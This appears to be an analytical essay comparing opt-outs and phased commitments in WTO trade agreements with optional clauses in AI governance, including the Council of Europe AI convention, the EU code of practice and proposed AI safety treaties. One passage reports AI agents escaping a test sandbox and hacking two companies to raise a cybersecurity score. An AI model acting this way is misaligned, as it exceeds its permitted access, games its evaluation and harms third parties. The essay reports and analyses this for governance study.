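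The same power contributed to the deadlock that followed, because WTO members take nearly all decisions by consensus. If each member had an independent 1% chance of objecting, a group of 23 (the original GATT membership) would reach consensus 79% of the time, and a group of 166 (the WTO's present size) would reach it 19% of the time. Real objections aren't independent, since countries form coalitions and put pressure on each other, but a larger and more varied membership makes consensus harder.

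WTO members launched the Doha Round in 2001 as another single undertaking and planned to finish it by January 2005. A ministerial meeting in Cancún collapsed in 2003. The *Financial Times* then called it absurd to impose competition and investment rules on countries too poor to keep diplomats at the WTO, and argued that all but the richest members should be free to opt in or out. In 2015, some members refused to reaffirm the round's mandate.

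Cornford, who quotes the editorial, gives a reason to doubt that options would have saved the round. The worst disputes were about tariffs and farm subsidies, and letting countries skip an investment agreement would not have helped settle them. Developing countries also suspected that optional deals would let rich members get what they wanted on new subjects and then stop negotiating on the old ones.

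Smaller groups did reach some agreements. In 1996, 29 participants agreed to abolish tariffs on computers and other information technology for all WTO members, once participants accounting for about 90% of world trade in these goods had joined. The number of participants has since more than doubled, and they now account for about 97% of the trade. A rulebook for telecommunications regulators spread in a similar way, and more than 90 members wrote it into their commitments, though some changed the text. But an attempt to abolish tariffs on environmental goods in the same way stalled in December 2016.

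The technology deal is the best example here of an optional commitment that most of the relevant countries came to accept. One reason is that manufacturers in many countries were buying foreign components, so abolishing the tariff cut their costs. A country that adopts stricter subsidy rules gets no such immediate benefit.

### Letting countries choose the date

In December 2013 ministers agreed on the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which introduced a different kind of option. The agreement deals with delays at borders by requiring members, for example, to publish their customs rules and let traders submit documents before goods arrive. It came into force in February 2017, after two thirds of WTO members had ratified it.

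Developed members had to apply everything at once. Each developing member sorted the agreement's measures into three categories:

| Category | When the country must apply the measure |
|---|---|
| A | When the agreement takes effect, or a year later for the least developed countries |
| B | On a later date that the country chooses |
| C | On a later date that the country chooses, after receiving outside help |

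Each country decides which category each measure goes in. A country with a modern customs computer system might put advance submission of documents in category A. Its neighbour might still use paper and put the same measure in category C, with a date seven years away and a request for equipment and training. Their obligations differ for those seven years, but both have accepted the same final rule, and the other members know when it should apply.

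Under the agreement, a country that expects to miss its date must warn the other members in advance. A developing country automatically gets up to 18 more months the first time it asks, and a least developed country gets up to three years. Any longer extension needs the approval of the committee that oversees the agreement. A country can also move a measure from category B to category C if it discovers that it needs help. These rules make delays visible and give governments an alternative to pretending to comply or openly breaking their promises.

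By 2024 the dates for roughly four fifths of all the commitments had arrived, according to the WTO's database, though the share was much lower for the least developed countries. The WTO calls this share the rate of implementation commitments. It includes a measure once the country's own date has passed, even if nobody has checked what happens at the border. Some countries have missed their dates and asked for extensions, often because the help they expected came late. Actual implementation is therefore probably lower than the official rate.

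The poorest countries risked little by joining, since they could set their own dates for most measures and make some measures conditional on aid. This fits the insurance view. But these terms may have worked because of the subject, since faster customs clearance helps the country that introduces it, whatever its trading partners do, and donors were willing to pay. Several duties also require members to act only "to the extent practicable", so a country can sometimes choose how much to do as well as when.

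### The investment agreement that India blocked

After 2017, groups of WTO members returned to opt-in negotiations on subjects where a deal among all members looked impossible. One group produced the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement. Governments that join agree to publish their rules for foreign investors and simplify the paperwork. The agreement doesn't open markets, protect investments or let investors sue governments.

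All 166 WTO members must consent before the investment facilitation agreement can be added to Annex 4 and become part of WTO law as an optional agreement. The IISD, a research institute, counted 129 members in support when ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, a June article by Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal in St. Martin News Network, put the number at 131, including 94 developing countries. South Africa and Türkiye had dropped their earlier objections, but India had not, and its objection was enough to keep the agreement out of Annex 4.

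*After Yaoundé* (2026), a commentary from the German development institute IDOS, gives the final count as 165 against 1. About 35 of the 165 hadn't joined the agreement but were willing to let the others go ahead.

India's stated objection was more about the WTO than about investment. According to India Shipping News' *The 14th Ministerial Conference of the WTO concluded on March 30, 2026* (2026), India said that adding the agreement risked eroding the WTO's founding principles, and that members should first agree on legal safeguards for all such deals. In *WTO's MC14 Ends in Deadlock, Exposes Deep Fault Lines* (2026), Srivastava, a former Indian trade official, argues that the block helped defend consensus decision-making, but warns India against standing alone.

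The concern has some basis. If any large group could bring its own agreement into the WTO, the remaining members would lose a bargaining tool and might later face pressure to accept rules they had no part in writing. The Tokyo Round codes are a precedent, since the countries that stayed out in 1979 had to accept revised versions of five of them in 1995.

Critics think India is mainly protecting its veto. IDOS notes that India already negotiates similar rules in its bilateral agreements. Mehta (2026), an Indian columnist, argues in *India's WTO Paradox* that the country's resistance clashes with its own economic reforms. Both could be right about India's investment policy without answering its argument about procedure, because a government can like a rule and still object to how others want to adopt it.

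In September 2026 India proposed what it called guardrails for plurilateral deals. According to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026), it would probably be a long time before anyone knew whether this meant India's resistance was softening. Other countries' positions are not entirely consistent either. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) noted that in October the African, Caribbean and Pacific group had nothing positive to say about plurilaterals, although two thirds of its members had joined the investment agreement. Governments may value a particular optional agreement but distrust a general right to create more.

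### Electronic commerce outside the rulebook

The group working on electronic commerce found a way around the veto, at least for now. About 90 members took part in talks that ended in 2024 with an agreement on digital trade, including online transactions and cybersecurity. In February 2025 the group asked to add the agreement to Annex 4 but failed to get consensus.

On 28 March 2026, at the Yaoundé conference, 66 WTO members decided to apply the Agreement on E-Commerce among themselves while they kept trying to bring it into the WTO. They account for about 70% of world trade, according to a joint statement published by Australia's foreign ministry, *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (DFAT, 2026). The agreement will take effect once 45 members have formally accepted it, and will bind only those that have. By June, 73 members supported the text, according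 to eTrade for all (2026), though supporting it is easier than ratifying it. The group was then aiming for the agreement to take effect in mid-2027, according to MLex's *WTO members target mid-2027 entry into force of e-commerce agreement* (2026).

The group still wanted to use the WTO's staff, and asked its director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, to act as depositary, the official who receives each country's acceptance. She agreed. India and Pakistan challenged this at the WTO's General Council in July, and the United States and Brazil shared their concern about the agreement's legal status. Pakistan said it accepted the agreement's contents but objected to using WTO institutions for a deal that the members hadn't approved. The United States said, "The E-Commerce Agreement is not a WTO agreement", as quoted in Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce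 deal* (2026).

The WTO's legal defence, according to Third World Network, was that its founding treaty does not prevent the director-general from acting as depositary for other agreements. Mohamadieh (2026), in *The unravelling of the WTO's institutional sanctity*, replies that the role commits WTO money and staff to an outside treaty and breaks with practice since 1995. The group answered India's questions in writing in September, but the argument continued. At the General Council on 5 and 6 October, the United States again criticised Okonjo-Iweala and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026).

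GATT members had a similar dispute in 1979. Adlung and Mamdouh report that developing countries resisted letting the GATT support codes they hadn't joined, and that members adopted the decision on non-signers' rights partly to overcome this resistance. A comparable promise might help now, but it would have to be clearer than the 1979 decision about which benefits non-signers can claim.

At the same conference, an expiry date worked against a common rule. Since 1998, WTO members had promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software and streamed films, and had renewed the promise each time it was about to run out. In Yaoundé they couldn't agree on how long to extend it, and it lapsed on 30 March. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) describes broad support for renewal, but some members blocked it. Nineteen members have since made their own pact,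 according to a Reuters report carried by The Nation (Thailand). Because the expiry date applied to the rule itself and not to an exemption from it, the countries that wanted to keep the rule had to win over every other member.

### Choices of date and choices of rule

Countries that could choose which trade rules to accept mostly kept their differences until something else changed. Most poorer members stayed outside the Tokyo Round codes for fifteen years, and accepted common rules only when refusing meant losing their place in the trading system. Procurement rules stayed optional, and most WTO members still haven't joined, though the number that have is growing. The information technology deal did spread voluntarily, probably because countries wanted cheaper components, which had little to do with the WTO.

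Letting countries choose when to comply is easier to bring to an end than letting them choose whether to comply. Under the Trade Facilitation Agreement, a country that does nothing becomes bound when its date arrives and must ask if it wants more time, whereas a country that did nothing under the Tokyo Round codes stayed out. Galbraith's work on the World Court suggests that this difference in defaults could matter a great deal, though here money and trained staff probably matter more.

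Negotiators should still be careful about calling a delay temporary. The least developed countries' extra time on intellectual property was meant to last eleven years, and on the present schedule it will last more than thirty-nine. For a company deciding whether to sell medicine or software in one of those countries, a rule that may apply in 2034 is hardly different from no rule.

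## Optional clauses in existing AI agreements

The first binding international treaty on AI lets each government decide how to deal with private companies and sets no deadline for governments to align their choices. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened this framework convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. It is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it deals more with harms such as discrimination and unlawful surveillance than with accidents involving the most advanced models. But its negotiators faced a problem that would probably arise for an AI safety agreement too: several governments, including the United States, did not want a treaty to bind their companies.

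### What the convention requires

Under the Council of Europe's text (2024), parties must take measures to protect privacy and equality, to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and to let people complain to an authority when a system violates their rights. Each party must also have an independent body to oversee compliance.

These duties are very general. A party must "adopt or maintain" measures, so it may rely on laws it already has. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the measures can include non-binding guidance, and the drafters did not intend to create new human rights obligations. A government with good existing laws could therefore comply without changing much, and Downs and colleagues thought this kind of compliance uninformative.

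Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that abstract duties aren't necessarily weak. The convention requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights law, and its principles could guide how that law develops. This is plausible because the European Court of Human Rights often draws on other treaties, but the effect would depend on future judgments.

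Article 3 determines which activities the duties cover.

| Activity | Rule in article 3 | What a party must do under the convention |
|---|---|---|
| AI in public authorities, and in companies acting for them | The convention applies | Carry out the convention's duties |
| AI in other private companies | The party must address the risks and declare how | Choose between the convention's duties and "other appropriate measures" |
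| AI that protects national security | The party "shall not be required" to apply the convention | Nothing, though it may apply the convention if it wishes |
| Research on systems not yet available for use | Excluded, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Very little |
| National defence | Outside the convention | Nothing |

If a welfare office hires a company to run software that decides who gets a benefit, the convention's duties cover that software for every party. They cover a bank's loan-approval software only if the government has chosen to apply them to private companies. A government that chooses other measures must still address the bank's software, but the explanatory report allows those measures to be voluntary.

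The government therefore has a duty concerning the bank, and largely decides what that duty requires. It has no duty concerning its army's software. For national security, it may apply the convention to its intelligence agencies but doesn't have to. It also doesn't have to announce its decision, so other parties may never know.

The national security clause in the Council of Europe's AI convention covers companies as well as government agencies, and Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a blanket exemption. But under the explanatory report, the convention still applies to ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and to a system's uses outside national security. If a company sells one surveillance program to a spy agency and to employers, only the agency's use is exempt. Other human rights treaties still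 apply to the agency, although they contain little about AI specifically.

The research exclusion matters more for advanced AI. A developer can train and study a powerful model without the convention applying, as long as its tests don't threaten anyone's rights. Once the developer makes the model available, the convention should in principle apply to its design and development as well. The text doesn't specify whether a model used only by the developer's own staff counts as available. The exclusion isn't complete, because parties must still exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks that arise in research.

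### Almost no reservations, but a free choice

The convention allows only one reservation. A federal state may reserve the right to take on obligations in a way that fits its division of powers, as long as the convention binds its central government. The central government must then inform its states or provinces of the provisions that fall under their powers and encourage them to act. This could matter a great deal in Canada, Switzerland and the United States, where states or provinces regulate many of the activities that AI affects.

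Article 3 weakens the ban on other reservations by letting a party do by declaration much of what it might otherwise have done by reservation. Under the Vienna Convention's general rules, other states can object to a reservation, and a reservation changes both states' obligations to each other in the same way. The AI convention has no procedure for accepting or rejecting a declaration about companies. The parties can discuss the declaration's effects when they meet, and each party must report on what it has done, first within two years of joining and then periodically.

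A party can change its declaration at any time. The Council of Europe says the drafters expected governments that choose other measures to develop their approach as they learn to regulate companies. But a government that has applied the full duties to companies can also switch to other measures later. The option does not expire, and a government can use it without paying a fee or showing that it needs it. On the terms view, governments would face little pressure to adopt the full duties.

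### How companies became optional

The organisers chose a general treaty partly to attract members. In December 2020, before negotiations began, a Council of Europe committee studied several designs and made the insurance argument for a framework convention: detailed rules might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules might hold back innovation.

The first drafts seem to have treated companies and public bodies alike. Stoyanova quotes early drafts that applied the convention "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", but Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* describes the first draft, from June 2022, as covering only systems that the public sector operates. Stoyanova's account is probably more reliable here because it cites the relevant article and because these drafts also defined AI "providers"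 and "users", which made no sense for a treaty about governments alone.

Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that the United States had been trying since the first day to limit the convention to public bodies, with support from Britain, Canada and Israel. By then, governments were settling the difficult questions in a drafting group closed to civil society and companies, partly because they didn't want their positions known. The committee's chair defended the secrecy by saying that delegates needed to be able to take positions without being quoted in public. The states' positions are still confidential, so accounts of who wanted what rely heavily on leaks.

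In July 2023 a new draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and several specific rights, including a right to human review. That December, the negotiators published a draft with three competing versions of the scope, which the Council of Europe (2023) labelled options A, B and C. The negotiators would have to pick one, so these were not optional provisions for the parties. Option A covered everybody. Option B covered public authorities and required each party to take "appropriate steps" about private entities. Option C covered everybody in principle, but required governments to address the risks from companies only "progressively".

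The talks stalled at a meeting in January 2024. According to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The United States wanted to let governments opt their companies in, while the EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government opted out. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reports that the European Commission objected to an automatic exemption because of the danger to human rights in the private sector.

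As with other defaults, the choice between the two proposals mattered mainly because it could sway governments without a firm view and affect which option looked normal. If governments had followed the default as closely as in Galbraith's study of World Court clauses, about sixteen of twenty parties would have covered companies under the EU's proposal, compared with one under the American proposal. The actual difference would probably have been smaller, because AI companies would have made sure governments noticed the clause.

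The negotiators settled the dispute by having no default. They completed the final text in mid-March 2024 after 18 months of talks, according to EEAS's *Text of first legally binding global instrument to address risks* (2024). The text resembles option B, except that each government must declare, when it signs or ratifies, which route it will take. A government that wants to leave its companies out of the convention's duties has to say so publicly, which the American proposal would not have required. But it does not have to depart from a rule that covers everyone else, as it would have under the EU's proposal.

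The national security clause became looser in the same period. One of the December versions exempted activities to protect "essential" national security interests "if" governments carried them out in line with international law. The final clause omits "essential" and says "with the understanding that" instead of "if", which makes compliance with international law closer to an assumption than a condition of the exemption. Another December version would have allowed exceptions only where they were necessary.

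The common baseline also changed. The December draft included a duty, still in brackets, to set up mechanisms for banning or suspending unacceptable uses of AI. The final convention requires each party only to "assess the need" for a ban or moratorium, and it omits a proposed article on protecting whistleblowers. Confidentiality makes it impossible to tell which of these changes were concessions to the United States and its allies and which had wider support.

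### The objections and the replies

On 5 March 2024, shortly before the last negotiating session, about 90 organisations and a group of academics signed AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024). They asked the negotiators to cover public bodies and companies equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. They argued that private companies supply most AI systems and operate many of them, so letting states leave these companies out would give them "a blank check".

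The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, had taken part in the talks as a member of the EU's delegation. In a statement on 11 March, the EDPS (2024) warned that such general and largely declarative provisions would "inevitably lead to divergent application". It also said that limiting the convention to public authorities would contradict the negotiators' instructions to write a treaty that cut across sectors, and that the draft had no "red lines", or uses of AI that every party would have to prohibit.

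The objection to general wording would remain even if every party had to apply the convention's duties to its companies, because parties could still interpret "adequate transparency" in very different ways. Removing the option would have extended the baseline to companies without making it much more precise. Red lines would have added more precision, because a ban on a specified use is easier to compare across countries than a duty to take appropriate measures.

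PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, objected after the negotiators had finished. In a unanimous opinion in April 2024, it called the separate treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole." It had no power to rewrite the text, so it urged all member states to choose, when ratifying the convention, to apply it fully to companies. It also hoped that the parties' later interpretation of the convention would help.

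The explanatory report addresses several of the critics' points, though the negotiators did not reply to them one by one. The duty concerning companies binds every party, and a government can't meet it merely by acknowledging the risks. A party also can't use the option to reduce its obligations under other human rights treaties. The drafters copied the defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's work. That is a good reason to exclude defence, but it doesn't explain why national security needed an exclusion as well.

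The reply about companies is only partly convincing. A binding duty that a government can meet with voluntary measures is hard to break. If a government publishes a guide to responsible AI and asks companies to follow it, other parties could argue that this isn't enough, but only on the basis of the convention's general purpose. The convention has no court or penalty for such a dispute, so the parties would have to negotiate.

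### Who has signed and what they chose

As of 29 June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which was not yet in force. The EU had ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, since it isn't a member state. All 27 EU countries are members, but none has signed in its own name. Unless some do, the three must come from the 19 members outside the EU. Fifteen of those have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not.

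The convention takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the convention would take effect on 1 May. The EU's first report on its own measures would be due two years later.

Three signatories have made declarations under article 3 about private companies.

| Signatory | Date of declaration | Choice |
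|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024, on signing | Apply the convention's duties to private actors |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025, on signing | Take other appropriate measures |
| EU | 15 May 2026, on ratifying | Apply the convention's duties through its AI Act and possibly other EU laws |
| The other 18 | None so far | Not yet known |

Two of the three chose the stricter route, but this is weak evidence that the convention is raising standards, because both seem to have chosen the version closest to their existing plans. The EU had adopted its AI Act, a detailed law on AI products and services, before it signed the convention, and it declared that it would carry out the duties through that law. Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market and generally adopts its rules, so it probably expected to have similar legislation anyway.

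Ukraine was not among the governments that reportedly demanded a choice, but the choice was open to everyone. Its declaration repeats the convention's wording without describing any measures, so other governments can tell from it which option Ukraine chose but not what Ukrainian companies must do. If Ukraine adopts the AI Act as part of its effort to join the EU, it could later change its declaration. That would look like the convergence that the insurance view predicts, although the main cause would be the prospect of EU membership.

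All five governments that had threatened to stay out signed, which is the strongest evidence that the option brought in members. Britain, Israel and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed on 11 February 2025. They might not have carried out their threat, but they reportedly refused a uniform text and then accepted one that included the option.

But signing the convention doesn't bind a state to carry it out, and none of the five had ratified it by late June 2026. None had declared how it would treat its companies either, and none needs to until it ratifies. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* described US Senate ratification of any major new human rights treaty as hard to imagine. If the Senate never ratifies this one, the negotiators will have made coverage of companies optional for every party in exchange for an American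 signature with little legal effect. The concession might still be worthwhile if it brings in Britain, Canada and Japan.

The negotiators could have limited the damage by offering the option only to states that showed why they needed it, or by making it lapse after some years. Either limit would have been harder to negotiate. The American companies at the centre of the dispute may follow much the same rules anyway, because the AI Act applies to them when they sell in the EU.

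The option about companies could widen participation only among a limited group of countries. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations and could sign straight away, and five have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China did not take part, so it can join only after the convention takes effect, and only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it.

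### A code that companies can sign in part

The AI Act, the law named in the EU's declaration, gives companies a different kind of choice. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that details how providers can meet these duties. Companies can sign any or all of its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing a "systemic risk".

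Most of the best-known Western developers signed the whole code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta still has to meet all its duties under the Act despite refusing to sign the code. A provider that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission warned in its guidelines that such companies might receive more requests for information. It can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The Act gave the Commission power, from August 2026, to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

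Declining a chapter of the code is closer to choosing a test method than to choosing an emission limit, because the company must still meet the same legal duty and changes only how it proves that it has. By contrast, a government that declines to apply the Council of Europe convention's duties to its companies changes what those companies have to do. This difference would disappear if the Commission accepted much weaker evidence from companies outside the code, because declining a chapter would then let a company meet a lower standard.

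The safety chapter also lets each company that signs it write its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. All signatories must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But because their criteria can differ, two signatories can each release models that the other would have held back. The Commission can challenge criteria that it considers too lax, so signatories have less freedom than they would under a purely voluntary promise.

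### The Seoul commitments and company-set limits

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies had already promised to set such limits. Sixteen developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds.

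The commitments were voluntary, and no government could enforce them. Each company also decided what the promise meant. Suppose one company treats a model as intolerable if it would help a biology student make a known virus, while another does so only if it would help an expert design a new one. A model that helps the student but not the expert crosses only the first company's threshold, so the second company can release it without extra safeguards and still keep its promise.

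Many of the companies did the part that was easiest to check, which was publishing a framework. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published frameworks in 2025. The frameworks covered many of the same dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the companies agreed less on when a danger becomes intolerable and what would happen then.

A company can also rewrite its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's reasoning is understandable, since holding back one model achieves less when a similar one is already available. But if several companies adopt such provisions, the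 least careful of them can lead all the others to loosen their limits. Their frameworks would then explicitly allow the sliding predicted by the dilution view.

Governments have since made part of the promise compulsory. The EU's code requires its signatories to have a safety framework, and companies that don't sign must meet the Act's underlying duties another way. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework that includes how they set and assess their thresholds. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

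The California law requires a developer to keep its promise but lets the developer write most of that promise itself. Breaking it can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company therefore risks a penalty if it sets a strict threshold and misses it, but can avoid that risk by setting a loose threshold and meeting it.

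## How far the comparison with AI safety holds

A careless AI developer could do more damage abroad than a country that picks a loose emission limit, which mostly pollutes its own air, or a phone operator that leaves out an optional protection, which mostly exposes its own subscribers. AI also differs from cars, phones and customs rules in who notices a missing safeguard, how many countries matter, what an inspector can check and how soon a rule goes out of date. These differences make optional provisions safer in some ways and more dangerous in others.

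### Harm that crosses borders

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Because this happened during a test, a government that checks only the products entering its market would have had nothing to check. An exemption for research might also leave such accidents outside the rules.

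For dangers of this kind, protection depends on the least careful developer, so an option that any major developer can use is risky. But many AI harms are more local. If a bank's software wrongly refuses loans, it mostly hurts applicants in the country that allowed it.

Experts disagree about how serious the cross-border dangers of AI are. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties and wrote one of their own. They note that some researchers think losing control of AI could lead to human extinction, while others doubt that this is likely or close.

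Experts also disagree about how well other countries could defend themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that well-built AI is likely to be one of the best defences against carelessly built AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in November, calling an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If they are right, one careless country matters less. The July break-ins are weak evidence against their view, since both victims were technology companies and presumably had better defences than most.

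### Who would punish a country for diverging

A customer can soon tell whether an AI model writes good code, but not whether its developer tested it for dangerous abilities. Buyers therefore put little pressure on a developer that leaves out a safeguard, as with the optional protections in 5G.

Amodei thinks market pressure is stronger than this. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion and gives no figures to support it. The pressure would probably be weaker on Chinese companies, which compete less for the same staff.

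Governments could create a penalty themselves. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify countries. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The review also cites a 2022 study which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. That finding fits the terms view, but nobody has tried such a penalty with AI safety.

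China would probably value access to advanced chips more than any other reward, but the United States isn't offering it. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in November 2026, and Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. A government can't easily withhold chips to hold a rival back and also offer them as a reward for complying. China has also ordered few of the best Nvidia chips it can buy with a licence, because it is developing its own. Bessent thinks China is many years behind, but if it catches up, foreign chips will be worth much less as a reward.

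### How many have to take part

An AI safety agreement could start with far fewer members than a trade agreement. Scholefield and colleagues think the agreement they propose would need the United States and China, and two governments can reach consensus more easily than the WTO's 166 members. There are also few leading AI developers. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that in September 2026 only six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Optional provisions for most other countries would therefore do little harm.

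But because there are so few major developer states, giving one of them an option is much more damaging. When one of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement declines a vehicle regulation, the other 61 can still share it. If an AI safety agreement has only two essential parties and one declines a duty, they have no common rule on that point.

Countries without leading developers still matter if they have enough chips. A company can train a model abroad, so the new American restrictions also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A small country that didn't have to monitor its data centres could attract the training that other countries restrict.

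Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want governments to ban superintelligent AI, would allow no country to stay outside the agreement. Their *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would deny AI chips to countries that don't join. It compares the danger of a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass nuclear exchange.

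### What inspectors can check

Most proposed treaties regulate models according to their training compute, the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train them. Large training runs need many chips, a building to hold them and a lot of electricity, so they are much easier to detect than the quality of a company's safety work.

Scholefield and colleagues rank ways to check compliance by feasibility. Tracking chip sales through customs and financial records is the easiest, followed by satellite and other remote sensing, then inspections, and finally devices in the chips. The easier methods mostly show where the chips are, so finding out what the chips are doing requires the harder ones.

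In the MIRI draft, a limit on chips can support a limit on training. Countries would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full theoretical speed would need two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP for a new model. At 40% of that speed, which is more realistic, they would need five. But further training of an existing model has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, which the same chips could reach in 73 days at full speed or about six months at 40%. A hidden cluster of this size could therefore be used to retrain an existing model illegally, though it would be a poor way to build a large new one.

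An option about compute is easier to police than one about safety testing, because other countries can at least measure the exempt country's compute. Safety testing is harder to verify, and the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, has said that evaluations can't yet "act as a 'certification' function".

### Rules that age in months

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, as developers found more efficient methods. At that rate, it would fall by 40% during the six-month objection period for a UN vehicle regulation. Two years after a limit of 10^24 FLOP was set, a developer could stay within it and build a model that would have needed eight times that much compute at the start. The pace may have changed since 2023.

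Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, both cited in the review, suggest revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. The worldwide car test, by comparison, still had separate regional limits eleven years after its adoption.

AI changes quickly, which makes delays more dangerous. A country that takes seven extra years to modernise its customs mainly slows its own trade, but a two-year delay in testing AI could cover several generations of models. The speed of change also strengthens the case for letting countries use different methods. A test that was adequate last year may now miss the most dangerous abilities, and a country that finds a better one shouldn't have to wait for everyone else before using it.

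### What the proposals leave optional

The main proposals differ in how much they would settle in advance.

| Proposal | What it would fix | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI safety treaty (2025) | Audits above a compute threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | The threshold, the use of safety cases, and how each country enforces a pause |
| MIRI draft treaty | A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, and monitoring of chips | Exceptions for particular activities |
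| Framework convention | General duties | Which later protocols to join |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Nothing yet | Whether, when and how to slow down |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) | Duties for frontier companies under American law | What other countries do |

The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose has no opt-outs, but it would give national AI safety institutes wide discretion. They would set the compute threshold, test the models and decide which risks are unacceptable. Proposals for the threshold range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, so a treaty that let each country choose within that range would have almost no common baseline.

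The institutes would also probably have to accept each other's test results, because security rules may stop them from examining foreign models closely. As with automated driving, one lenient authority could then undermine the others.

The MIRI draft allows exceptions for activities rather than countries. For example, ten of the fifteen members of an executive council could permit larger training runs for medical technology. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's agency could change the training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The United States and China would each have a permanent council seat but no veto, so a majority could tighten the limit even if both objected. This would keep the rule up to date, but it seems very unlikely that either government would agree to it.

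Changing the main text would be much harder. Under *Article XIV* of If Anyone Builds It, one third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and every party must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Silence also counts as consent for new UN vehicle regulations, but here a single objection would block the amendment for everyone.

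A framework convention leaves the most to be decided later. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others have proposed one with nine possible protocols, on sharing the benefits of AI, addressing its risks and making joint decisions. A government could join the protocols on benefits and skip those on risks. Drafters could prevent this by reserving the benefits for countries that join both kinds of protocol, but they would then have to settle at the start some of the hardest questions, which a framework convention is meant to postpone.

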